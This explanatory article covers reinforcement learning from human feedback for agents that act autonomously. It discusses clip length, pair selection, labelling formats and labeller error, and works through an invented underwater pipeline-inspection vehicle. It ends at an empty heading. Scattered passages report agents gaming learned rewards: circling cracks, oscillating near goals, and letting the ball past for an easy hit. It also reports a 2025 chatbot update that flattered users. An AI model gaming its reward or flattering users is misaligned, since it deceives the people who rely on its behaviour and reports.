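# Learning a reward function from human judgements of an agent's own behaviour, for use in autonomous deployment

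## What the method does and when it is needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent, a program that controls something such as a robot or a game character, on a task whose goal nobody has written down as a formula. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a program fits a numerical model to their judgements, and the agent practises until its behaviour scores well on that model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits the method with a decisive part in turning large language models towards what people want from them, and most readers will have met it there. But researchers developed it in robotics and simulated control, where the finished agent may have to work for hours or months with nobody watching.

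### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside that network. A reward function guides these adjustments by giving a number to each step of behaviour, such as the points just scored in a video game. A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions from one run, and a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory (called a "trajectory segment" in papers).

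Training aims at a large total over time, so a good policy will accept a poor step now for better ones later. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, write the quantity in the standard way:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s_h is the situation at step h, and r is the reward function. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps a little over a third of its value. E is an average over many runs, because both the world and the policy are partly random.

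All of this assumes that somebody has supplied r. The true reward is the score that captures what people actually intended. Experimenters who work with video games have it because the game keeps score, so they can hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to evaluate the result. Outside such benchmarks nobody has the true reward, so a reward model learned from human judgements is used in its place.

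*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which the agent starts with a random policy and acts. A program cuts pairs of clips from recordings of its behaviour and sends them to a human labeller, who says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. Supervised learning adjusts this model until the clips that people preferred tend to have the higher totals. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the changed behaviour provides new clips to judge. Acting, judging and fitting all happen at the same time, so the agent never waits for an answer. The process continues until the people in charge are satisfied with the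 behaviour, when they stop judging and deploy the agent.

### Why judge, and not program or show

Reward functions are hard to write. A robot that scrambles eggs needs a reward that a computer can calculate from the robot's sensors, but no sensor directly measures whether eggs are well scrambled. Designers usually settle for something measurable that tends to go along with success, and the agent can then earn reward without succeeding. Expertise helps little. Engineers have studied robotic grasping for decades and devised various formulas for grip stability, yet Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) note in *Active Reward Learning* that grasps chosen by those formulas do worse than grasps learned from a person who guided the robot's arm by hand.

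That result supports using demonstrations, which are the obvious choice whenever somebody can do the task well. Starting from demonstrations also spares the agent a long period of random exploration. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, cite a network that learned to steer a car from camera images after about a hundred hours of human driving. Often, though, nobody can supply the demonstration. A robot may have more moving parts than any set of controls can handle, and flying a helicopter takes a trained pilot. Controlling a robot's arm to throw a basketball is hard even for someone who throws well. Even when someone can demonstrate the task, many different reward functions explain the same demonstration equally well, so the learner cannot tell which one the demonstrator had in mind. Learners also struggle to outperform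 their teachers. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't perform a task the way they would want a machine to perform it.

The usual example of a task that people can neither program nor demonstrate is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of little more than one jointed leg. No person can demonstrate a backflip in that body, and Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward for it, but anyone can see whether the robot has done one. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they trained Hopper to flip, land upright and flip again. They did the judging themselves, so the backflip is weak evidence that the method works with outside judges. Their standard test tasks are better evidence, because hired contractors with a sentence or two of instruction did most of the judging.

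A person can also reward the agent live, at every step. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, the best-known system of this kind. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER uses these presses to fit a model of how much approval each action will earn in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. In Tetris, nine trainers brought their agents to an average of about 66 cleared lines by the third game. Some other algorithms eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but they need thousands of games and had learned nothing by the third. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a later version, Deep TAMER, which treats each signal as −1, 0 or +1 and replaces the simple model with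 a deep network.

TAMER also learns a model and keeps acting on it after the trainer has gone, so it is closer to learning from judged samples than it first looks. One difference is in what the predicted number means. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the consequences of an action, so they treat a key press as a judgement of the action just taken. The agent therefore maximises immediate approval, without adding up future rewards. With a reward model fitted to clips, the agent does add up the predicted rewards, and it learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high total. It can therefore find solutions, good or bad, that the labeller would never have thought of.

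The other difference is that a live trainer must respond while the agent is acting, whereas a labeller can judge recorded clips later. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car rocks itself out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in under 200 milliseconds, so they had to spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

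### What the judgements cost

Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with human judgements on less than 1% of what the agents did. For Atari console games, a standard test, they collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, each between two clips of at most two seconds. That is at most about six hours of footage, compared with thousands of hours of play. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives the share as around 0.1%, which fits the Christiano team's estimate that a learned reward model reduces the human feedback needed roughly a thousandfold.

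Giving 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Renting a machine with one graphics processor cost about $25 a day. Christiano and colleagues conclude that asking even fewer questions would gain little, since the computing already costs about as much as the human labour.

Leike and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the experiments, are less satisfied, writing that several hundred to several thousand pairs is still too many for real-world problems. The two views could both hold, because the $36 pays for someone who can tell at a glance which stretch of a video game went better, while a specialist costs more per hour and takes longer to judge. The low total also depends on practice being cheap. A game emulator can run day and night for very little money, but a physical robot wears out, so the cost argument applies to physical machines only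 to the extent that most of the practice can be done in a simulator.

### Where the method came from

In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. One of the proposals, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, was meant for swarms of small robots. Swarms are hard for every older approach because the goal belongs to the swarm as a whole, so no one knows what reward a single robot should get, and no expert can demonstrate how it should act. In their scheme the robot runs a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program learns from the rankings to estimate a policy's quality. The robot then searches for a new policy that scores well on this estimate and differs from those the expert has already seen. The robot can calculate this estimate on board from its own sensor and motor logs alone,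 so it can still assess its own behaviour when the expert is out of reach.

Akrour and colleagues followed a year later with *APRIL*, which chooses the next policy to show the expert so that the answer will be as useful as possible. It needed only a couple of dozen rankings to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment, both small problems.

The expert in these schemes ranks whole runs. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) instead had the expert compare pairs of short snippets that begin from the same situation, arguing that people find these easier to assess. But their expert was a program that compared each snippet with a hand-designed target policy, so their results support the mathematics but are little evidence of how the method works with people. Daniel and colleagues returned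 to a human judge and a real robot arm. They asked for a numerical rating only when the reward model was too uncertain without one. They also found that a reward model learned from grasping a box could be used to train the arm to grasp a pestle. This is an early example, though only a single one, of a learned reward that stayed useful outside its original task.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues mainly scaled the method up. Akrour's group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and hand-chosen features, while the new agents had to control dozens of joints or interpret raw game images. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, because people can judge a clip of one or two seconds quickly. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, with language models.

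### When nobody is there to judge

The experiments above stop once the policy performs well. An agent built to do a job then moves from supervised training to deployment. During supervised training, people see samples of the agent's current behaviour and can change how it develops. If the clips show bad behaviour, the labellers rate those clips lower. Leike and colleagues call this chance to spot and correct bad behaviour a crucial part of any safety system. Once the agent is deployed, its actions have real consequences and nobody can correct it in time.

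The key condition in that definition is "in time", and a correction can fail to meet it for several reasons. One is distance. A radio signal takes up to about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so an operator on Earth sees a rover's mistake long after the rover has made it. An agent can also act too quickly for even a person in the same room to correct it, as in Mountain Car, where it acts every 150 milliseconds. In other cases there is no usable link. Seawater, for example, absorbs radio signals within metres, and sound travels farther but is slow and carries very little data.

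The number of agents is a less absolute obstacle to human supervision. Suppose ten thousand copies of an agent each meet one doubtful case an hour, and a labeller settles a case in four seconds, about the pace of Christiano's contractors. A dozen people could handle those cases. Watching every copy all the time would take ten thousand people, and no owner will pay for that. Supervision of many copies is therefore possible in principle but mostly absent in practice, and it depends on whether the agent can identify its own doubtful cases.

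### An invented example: the pipeline inspector

The later steps use an invented underwater vehicle as an example, with illustrative numbers. The vehicle inspects 40 kilometres of seabed pipeline in a 12-hour dive, with no cable and no usable link to the surface. It has a camera with a lamp, a sonar, a depth gauge, a compass and a battery meter. Ten times a second, it sets the power of six thrusters, the tilt of the camera and the brightness of the lamp, which makes 432,000 decisions per dive. It can also break off the inspection and surface.

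The inspection vehicle's owner wants what a good human inspector would provide: clear pictures of the whole pipe, a longer look at anything that might be a crack or a leak, no contact with the pipe, no clouds of silt, and enough battery left to return. These goals are hard to write as a formula. A reward for each metre of pipe that passes the camera encourages the vehicle to move so fast that its pictures blur. A penalty for speed helps, but the right speed depends on what is in view. If the reward is for each suspected crack, the vehicle can increase its score by circling one crack repeatedly or by photographing shadows. The owner could keep adding corrections, but each would need a weight against all the others. For example, the owner would have to decide how many metres of unseen pipe are as bad as one bump.

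Demonstration is more practical here than for a backflip, because a pilot can drive the vehicle on a cable in the harbour. But the pilot works six thrusters through one joystick and has never had to finish a dive on a battery. The owner has two inspectors who have watched pipeline footage for years and can tell within seconds which of two passes over a weld is better. The plan is to train mainly in a simulator, for 2,000 hours of simulated diving, with some cabled runs in the harbour as a check. The inspectors will compare 2,000 pairs of ten-second clips. The vehicle will dive alone on the basis of these judgements, which cover about eleven hours of footage, a little over 0.5% of the simulated experience.

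## Choosing which behaviour to show

The inspection vehicle's 2,000 hours in the simulator will yield 720,000 ten-second clips, enough for about 260 billion pairs. The two inspectors have time to compare 2,000 pairs. Before they start, the owner has to decide how long a clip should be and where clips can come from while the vehicle still performs badly. A program then has to pick the pairs, either at random or by estimating how useful each answer would be.

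### How long a clip should be

A labeller has to work out what is happening in a clip before judging it. Christiano and colleagues found that this took a while even for short clips, while for longer clips judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The reward model learned more from a longer clip, but less per frame. Lengthening a very short clip therefore provides more information for little extra judging time, while lengthening an already long one takes time that would be better spent on another pair. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest length at which judging time was linear, and ended up with 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games.

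The vehicle's owner can look for the same point by timing the inspectors. Suppose they watch both clips side by side and need 11 seconds to judge a pair of two-second clips, 12 seconds for five-second clips, 15 for ten-second clips, 30 for twenty-second clips and 60 for forty-second clips. Up to ten seconds, extra footage adds little judging time. Beyond that, doubling the clip length doubles the judging time, so ten seconds is the length to use.

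Clips can be too short. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robot tasks and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LEMUR*. Their method learns a separate reward model for each of several people with conflicting wishes, and trains a set of policies that balance those wishes differently. On a simulated running robot, two programs stood in for the people, and each answered 300 comparisons between clips of 50 steps, 35 steps or one step. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps of training, while agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. However, 300 pairs of 50-step clips contain 30,000 steps of behaviour, against 600 for the single-step pairs. The experiment therefore supports using longer clips when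 the number of questions is fixed, but it doesn't show which length is best per hour of a person's time, because a program needs no time to watch.

A clip length that makes efficient use of the labeller's time may still be wrong for the task. In the Atari game Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing. Some faults also take time to appear. If the inspection vehicle fires a thruster at the seabed, the silt rises a few seconds later, and a clip that ends before then misses the fault. In some tasks only the final outcome counts. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used recordings of real robots handling objects. Each recording had a single label, success or failure, for the whole attempt, so they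 had to compare complete attempts. Such comparisons give the reward model little information about which steps mattered.

Also, viewers can judge only what is visible in a clip. The standard simulated-robot tasks penalise large motor forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because forces don't show on video. The vehicle's battery drain doesn't show either. The owner can include the battery meter in the picture, but the reading barely changes in ten seconds, so clips this short are a poor way to teach the vehicle to save power for the trip home.

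The owner also chooses whether the two clips in a pair start from the same situation. Wilson and colleagues started both from the same situation, which prevents a lucky start from being mistaken for good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume that they could reset the environment to a chosen state, so their clips generally started from different situations, and their method still worked. The vehicle's simulator can be reset, so the owner can easily show two passes over the same weld. But a reward model trained only on such pairs would learn little about how a good pass over a weld compares with a good pass over bare pipe, and it has to score both on the same scale.

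### Where the first clips come from

An untrained policy is the easiest source of behaviour to show. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons from such a policy in the robot tasks, and 500 out of 5,500 in Atari. In Atari they also fitted the reward model to these comparisons before the agent started learning from the model, to lower the risk that meaningless rewards would leave the agent permanently stuck with a bad policy.

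However, untrained agents behave mostly aimlessly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out that if an agent explores only at random, its clips lack variety and a labeller can't convey much by comparing them. Their agents made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore.

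One remedy begins with an expert who plays the game a few times. Supervised learning trains a policy to copy the expert, and a program cuts the first clips from games this policy plays. The labeller compares 500 pairs of these clips, a reward model learns from the answers, and the usual cycle of acting, judging and fitting begins. An optional step adds comparisons without further human labelling. For each clip in the first batch, the program picks a random clip of the expert's play and records the expert's clip as better. Since 500 pairs contain 1,000 clips, this adds 1,000 comparisons.

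Ibarz and colleagues tested the protocol on nine games, mostly with a synthetic labeller that answered from the game score. Demonstrations helped greatly in four of them. In Q*bert, agents that started from demonstrations did better with 1,100 comparisons than agents without demonstrations did with 6,800. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. In the driving game Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse, which Ibarz and colleagues attributed to the expert's rather poor play. The automatic comparisons seem open to the same problem, since they rank an expert's worst seconds above anything the copy does. In Private Eye, however, training on comparisons seriously harmed the agent's performance unless the automatic ones were included.

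When nobody can demonstrate the task, an agent can at least practise being varied. Adikari and colleagues begin with a phase in which no one judges anything and the agent earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here s_t is the current situation and s_t^k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored situations, so the reward is large when the closest earlier situations are far away. Agents that skipped this phase improved faster at first but finished with lower scores.

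A competent pilot doesn't ram the pipe, so inspectors who see only demonstrations never judge a collision, and the reward model's prediction for one is unreliable. This gap matters for a vehicle that will later operate alone, but filling it with real collisions would mean wrecking the vehicle. ReQueST, a method that Reddy and colleagues published in 2020, uses hypothetical behaviour instead. It first learns a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions from recordings. It then searches within this model for trajectories that would be useful to ask about, such as those to which several reward models give conflicting rewards, or those with an unusually high or low predicted reward. The person sees these trajectories as clips and can judge a collision that never took place. Searching for high predicted reward is especially useful because it can find bad behaviour that the reward model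 overrates before any agent has been trained to produce it. The method's weak point is the learned model of the world. If the recordings contain no collisions, a synthetic collision may look nothing like a real one, and the person would then be judging an event that couldn't happen.

The owner of the inspection vehicle already has a simulator, so staging an accident is easier. A program places the vehicle a metre from the pipe at full speed and lets it crash. The clip is only as realistic as the simulator's physics, but no hardware is at risk. Of the first 500 pairs, the owner might, for example, take 300 from a policy that copies the pilot's harbour runs and 200 from staged accidents and near misses.

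### How a program can rank the candidates

Uniform sampling draws pairs of clips at random from the recorded behaviour. It needs no calculation, and the pairs show each kind of behaviour about as often as it occurs in the recordings. The drawback is that rare events seldom appear. If one clip in 200 shows a suspected crack, only about 1% of random pairs include one, so the inspectors would see about 20 such pairs out of 2,000.

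The alternatives rank pairs of clips by how uncertain the reward model is about them. A single network's output is not a reliable measure of its uncertainty, so Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different sample of the same answers. In sampling by ensemble disagreement, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, each model predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. Entropy sampling instead averages the predictions and keeps the pairs whose average is closest to 50%.

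Expected information gain asks how much the answer would help to identify the right reward model. Zhou and Biyik write it as

$$I(\theta; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid \theta, Q)\right]$$

where Q is the pair, y is the person's answer and θ stands for the numbers inside the reward model. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if one knew which reward model was right, because people's answers are partly random. What is left after the subtraction is the part that asking can remove.

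Suppose the vehicle's program has three reward models, equally plausible so far, and three candidate pairs of clips. In the bare-pipe pair, both clips show clean pipe on nearly identical passes. In the speed pair, the left clip shows a slow pass with sharp pictures and the right clip a faster pass with slightly blurred ones. In the bump pair, the left clip shows a pass without contact and the right clip shows the vehicle brushing against the pipe. The percentages are illustrative and give each model's probability that an inspector will prefer the left clip.

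| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Entropy of the average prediction | Average of the three entropies | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pipe | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Speed | 80% | 50% | 30% | 0.042 | 0.997 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Bump | 98% | 98% | 60% | 0.032 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Each method selects a different pair. Entropy sampling selects the bare-pipe pair, which wastes the inspector's time because all three models predict a toss-up and neither answer favours any of them. Disagreement selects the speed pair, where the predictions are furthest apart. Information gain selects the bump pair, because an answer there can be decisive. If the inspector prefers the clip with the bump, model 3's probability of being right rises from 33% to 91%. No answer on the speed pair raises any model's probability above 50%.

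There is a good case against the bump pair, though. All three models already put the clean pass ahead and differ only in how sure they are. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that questions should go to pairs for which the order itself is still open. For each pair they estimate the difference in reward and put a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the order is settled, however wide the interval is. Their program therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

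$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

On this view the speed pair comes first. Choosing this way can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose there are d unrelated kinds of pair, one nearly tied, with a difference of ε, and the rest clear. A program that chooses questions only by the width of the intervals spreads them almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while Zhao and Jun's needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

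Which pair to ask about depends on how the reward model will be used. If it only has to predict which of two clips is better, the bump pair is a poor question. But an agent adds up rewards, so it matters how much worse a bump is than a blurred picture. An underwater vehicle whose reward model ranks every pair correctly could still accept a bump to get twenty sharp photographs. Christiano and colleagues note that the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning in robot control.

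### Whether choosing beats chance

In games and robot control, choosing pairs by disagreement within a small ensemble has had little or no advantage over choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with random pairs, using synthetic labels, with five runs per robot task and three per Atari game. They found that choosing by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks. They had described the method as a crude approximation to information gain. Ibarz and colleagues found that it didn't improve on random selection in Atari and slowed down updates of the reward model, so they went back to random pairs.

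Adikari and colleagues improved results by entropy sampling from a pool of ten times as many candidates as they needed. The improvement was consistent over five runs but small compared with the effect of clip length, and they conclude that how much behaviour a question covers matters more than which clips it contains. Their evidence comes from one running task in which programs answered the questions. Selection would compare better with human labellers, because longer clips take more time to watch and better-chosen clips of the same length don't.

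The most discouraging results for active selection come from language models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on judgements supplied by other programs. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Actively selecting pairs never gave a meaningfully better result than random selection in how often the judging program preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and each round of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long. However, one small model, Gemma-2B, lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard ability tests when it trained on random pairs under two of the judging programs, because a few runs collapsed, and lost almost nothing with active selection. For an agent that will act alone, avoiding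 a rare bad run may be worth the extra computing time, although an owner who can recognise a collapsed run can also discard it and train again.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a vehicle. First, Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which finds the prompts where the model is least certain of its output and then picks the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. The model already predicts a strong preference in those pairs, so this is nearly the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. Second, a language model, unlike a new control policy, starts with so much knowledge that even its random outputs are sensible and varied. Oh and colleagues give this as the reason random sampling did well.

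Better estimates of a reward model's uncertainty seem to help. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing this uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 runs per task and only 60 questions per run. Information gain was the only criterion under which all five did at least as well as with random pairs, while at least one did worse under disagreement and under entropy. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in the network's parameters, updates it after every answer, and can then generate as many plausible reward models as the calculation needs. They used 100, compared with five for the ensemble, and training was still about five times faster. PreferenceEKF matched or beat the other four methods at predicting answers to new questions.

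The gain in prediction was less clear in the agents' behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models from all the active methods, the policies performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. The study also used fixed sets of recordings, so the pool of candidates didn't change as an agent improved. When crowd workers gave the answers instead of a program, none of the methods predicted those answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to disagreement between the workers.

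Zhao and Jun's method also did well in tests, predicting held-out choices better than random sampling and four other active methods. They used a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers, trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, asked questions in batches of 50 and averaged 50 runs. In a synthetic test, a program that always asked about the pair closest to a tie did far worse than random sampling. Of the 100 pairs, 40 were close calls that all depended on the same feature, so the program kept returning to that feature and learned little about the others.

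The results favour active choice when answers are few and hard to get, when most candidates are repetitive but some are informative, and when uncertainty is measured by something better than the disagreement among three networks. When behaviour is varied and thousands of answers are easy to get, random pairs are hard to improve on. No method based on disagreement will find a mistake that all the reward models share. If all three networks are equally wrong about silt, their predictions match, and the program doesn't select behaviour involving silt for people to judge.

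Selection should help for the inspection vehicle, because its labellers are specialists and long stretches of its footage show only clean pipe. The simplest improvement needs no estimate of uncertainty. The simulator's log records where every crack is and how close the vehicle came to the pipe, so a program can pick out the rare clips directly. Of the 1,500 pairs that remain after the first batch, the owner draws 500 from clips with cracks or near contact, selects 500 by information gain from a pool of 5,000, and takes 500 at random (illustrative numbers). The random pairs are also needed to measure how often the reward model agrees with the inspectors on ordinary stretches of pipe, because pairs selected for difficulty would understate that agreement.

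## Collecting human judgements

The selected pairs go to the two inspectors. The reward model will also learn any slips and misunderstandings in their answers, so the owner has to settle what the inspectors see, which answers they may give and how they should decide.

### What the labeller does

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors viewed two clips on a web page and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose one, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in the clip itself.

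Several tasks came with a rule for close calls. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, people compared movement to the right first and used the height of the body only to break ties. For a robot arm that had to reach a dot, they preferred a clip where the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout to one where it was near the dot for part of the time and far away for the rest. Without such rules, two careful people could give opposite answers about the same pair of clips.

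Contractors judging Atari clips first played the game for five minutes, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played. They had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so an agent earned no credit for having more lives left. This suits the reward model, which has to score each step from what is happening at that moment.

The program stores the two clips together with a pair of numbers that records the answer:

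| Answer | What the program stores |
|---|---|
| First clip is better | (1, 0) |
| Second clip is better | (0, 1) |
| Equally good | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Cannot compare | Nothing: it discards the pair |

If a contractor rates two clips as tied, fitting pushes the reward model's predicted total rewards for them closer together. A "can't tell" answer has no effect on the model, and the instructions asked contractors to use it only when they were really confused.

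If one of the inspection vehicle's thrusters stirs up so much silt that the pipe vanishes from view, an inspector may well press "can't tell", and the program then throws away the clips that show the mistake. The owner should therefore tell inspectors to count silt raised by the vehicle against it, and should also rank the goals for them. For example, inspectors could choose a clip without contact over a clip with it. If neither shows contact, they would choose the clip that is more useful for finding a crack, and use speed only to break ties.

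### Scores, named qualities and reasons

A labeller could score each clip instead of comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people made them more consistently than they gave scores, especially in robot control. They also tried both formats with a program as the labeller. For scoring, the program gave each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, probably because the totals vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. In Atari, where the experimenters reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. If anything, the test favoured scores, because a program, unlike a person, always applies the scale in the same way.

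Comparisons carry little information, which Ibarz and colleagues put at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. An answer shows which clip is better but not by how much, so the answer is the same whether a clip worth 10 is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if other pairs happen to provide that information. The owner can supply such pairs by staging harder choices in the simulator, such as whether a light bump with a perfect view of a crack is better than a bump-free pass that misses it.

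An overall comparison also doesn't show which quality decided it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show labellers two complete attempts by a robot and ask which was better on each of several named qualities, such as speed or smoothness. In some tasks the labellers name the qualities themselves. A network takes the video and the name of a quality and outputs a score for that quality. The policy learns which actions go with which scores, so an operator can ask it for high scores on every quality.

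In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm moved toast from a tray to a plate. In some pairs of attempts, one used the bare gripper, which is unhygienic, while the other used the spatula but dropped the toast. People can easily say which attempt is cleaner but struggle to say which is better overall. Across four tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task, policies trained on judgements of named qualities such as cleanliness succeeded 75% of the time on average. Policies trained on overall preferences succeeded 34% of the time, even though Torne and colleagues collected about as many answers for them in most tasks. Each answer about a named quality also took less time, by a factor of about 1.85, because people gave several answers after viewing a pair once.

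Much of this gain may come from how the policy used the scores. In a simulated task of sorting objects into boxes, the full method succeeded 84% of the time and methods using overall preferences 73 to 79%, a gap within the margin of error. A version that averaged the qualities into a single score, and trained its policy by a different method, succeeded only 18% of the time. These results support asking about separate qualities when the policy also keeps them separate, but they don't show a benefit when the qualities are merged into one reward, as the pipeline vehicle's owner plans to do.

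The format also affects how much behaviour the inspectors can judge in a given time. If they judged five qualities per pair and saved time at the same rate, each pair would take about 40 seconds instead of 15. In the 8.3 hours needed for 2,000 overall comparisons, they would judge about 740 pairs and give 3,700 answers (illustrative numbers), so the reward model would be trained on more answers about fewer situations.

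Labellers can also add a reason to an ordinary comparison. Suppose that in every pair the preferred clip shows a robot picking up a large red box and the other shows it picking up a small blue one. A reward model can then predict every answer correctly from colour alone. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use a short sentence such as "the cube is larger" to prevent this. A language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers ψ, and a second network converts each clip into a list φ of the same length. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

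$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training requires the first part to account for the labeller's choice, and penalises the network if the remainder accounts for it instead. This forces information about colour into the remainder, where it can do less harm.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training and always blue afterwards. A reward model trained without reasons on this task and one other ranked 60% of the new pairs correctly. Accuracy was 82% when the training pairs came with reasons, and 78% when only a quarter of them did. The benefit was less consistent when Hwang and colleagues trained on four tasks together. Adding reasons raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling a cube from 91% to 86%.

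A program wrote all these answers and reasons, so every reason given was the true one. People sometimes give a sensible reason that had little to do with their choice. Still, the vehicle's owner could collect a few hundred reasons with little effort, and they could help. If most cracks in the simulator happen to lie on rusty pipe, a reason such as "the crack stays in view" could keep the reward model from learning to reward rust.

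### How people differ from a program that knows the score

Experimenters often use programs instead of people to label behaviour, so it matters how well their results carry over to human labels. Christiano and colleagues compared the two, using contractors who took three to five seconds per answer. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, so in the worst case a project needs about twice as many. In most Atari games, people did as well as the program or slightly worse, and often matched its results when it gave 40% fewer answers. Each human result came from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

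Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes and inconsistency between contractors account for part of the gap. Contractors' irregular hours are another likely cause, since many answers could cover behaviour from one short period of training while few covered other periods.

People did better than the program on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips where it stood upright. The benchmark's own reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than the human judgements. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes other cars. Labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the true score.

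Reward shaping means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, and it can backfire. Ibarz and colleagues expected it to help in games that are hard to explore. Their labellers favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but these answers created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The labellers did this even though their instructions told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, so such an instruction doesn't reliably prevent shaping.

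Ant and these games probably differ in whether the encouragement stays compatible with the task. A walking robot has to stay upright throughout. But an agent rewarded for approaching a ladder can step back and approach it again, gaining reward each time unless stepping back is penalised as much as approaching is rewarded. Similarly, an inspector who favours clips in which the vehicle turns towards a possible crack could teach it to swing back and forth beside the pipe.

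People may also want something different from what the experimenter measures. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and taking an easy hit after the restart. People can even approve in the moment of behaviour that is against their interests. For example, user ratings helped make a 2025 update of the chatbot GPT-4o flatter its users.

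Ibarz and colleagues found that labellers made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers. When they added mistakes at this rate to synthetic answers, performance fell only slightly in most games, but it fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge. The fitting step can allow for some random mistakes, but it can't correct one that a labeller makes consistently.

### What the labeller cannot see

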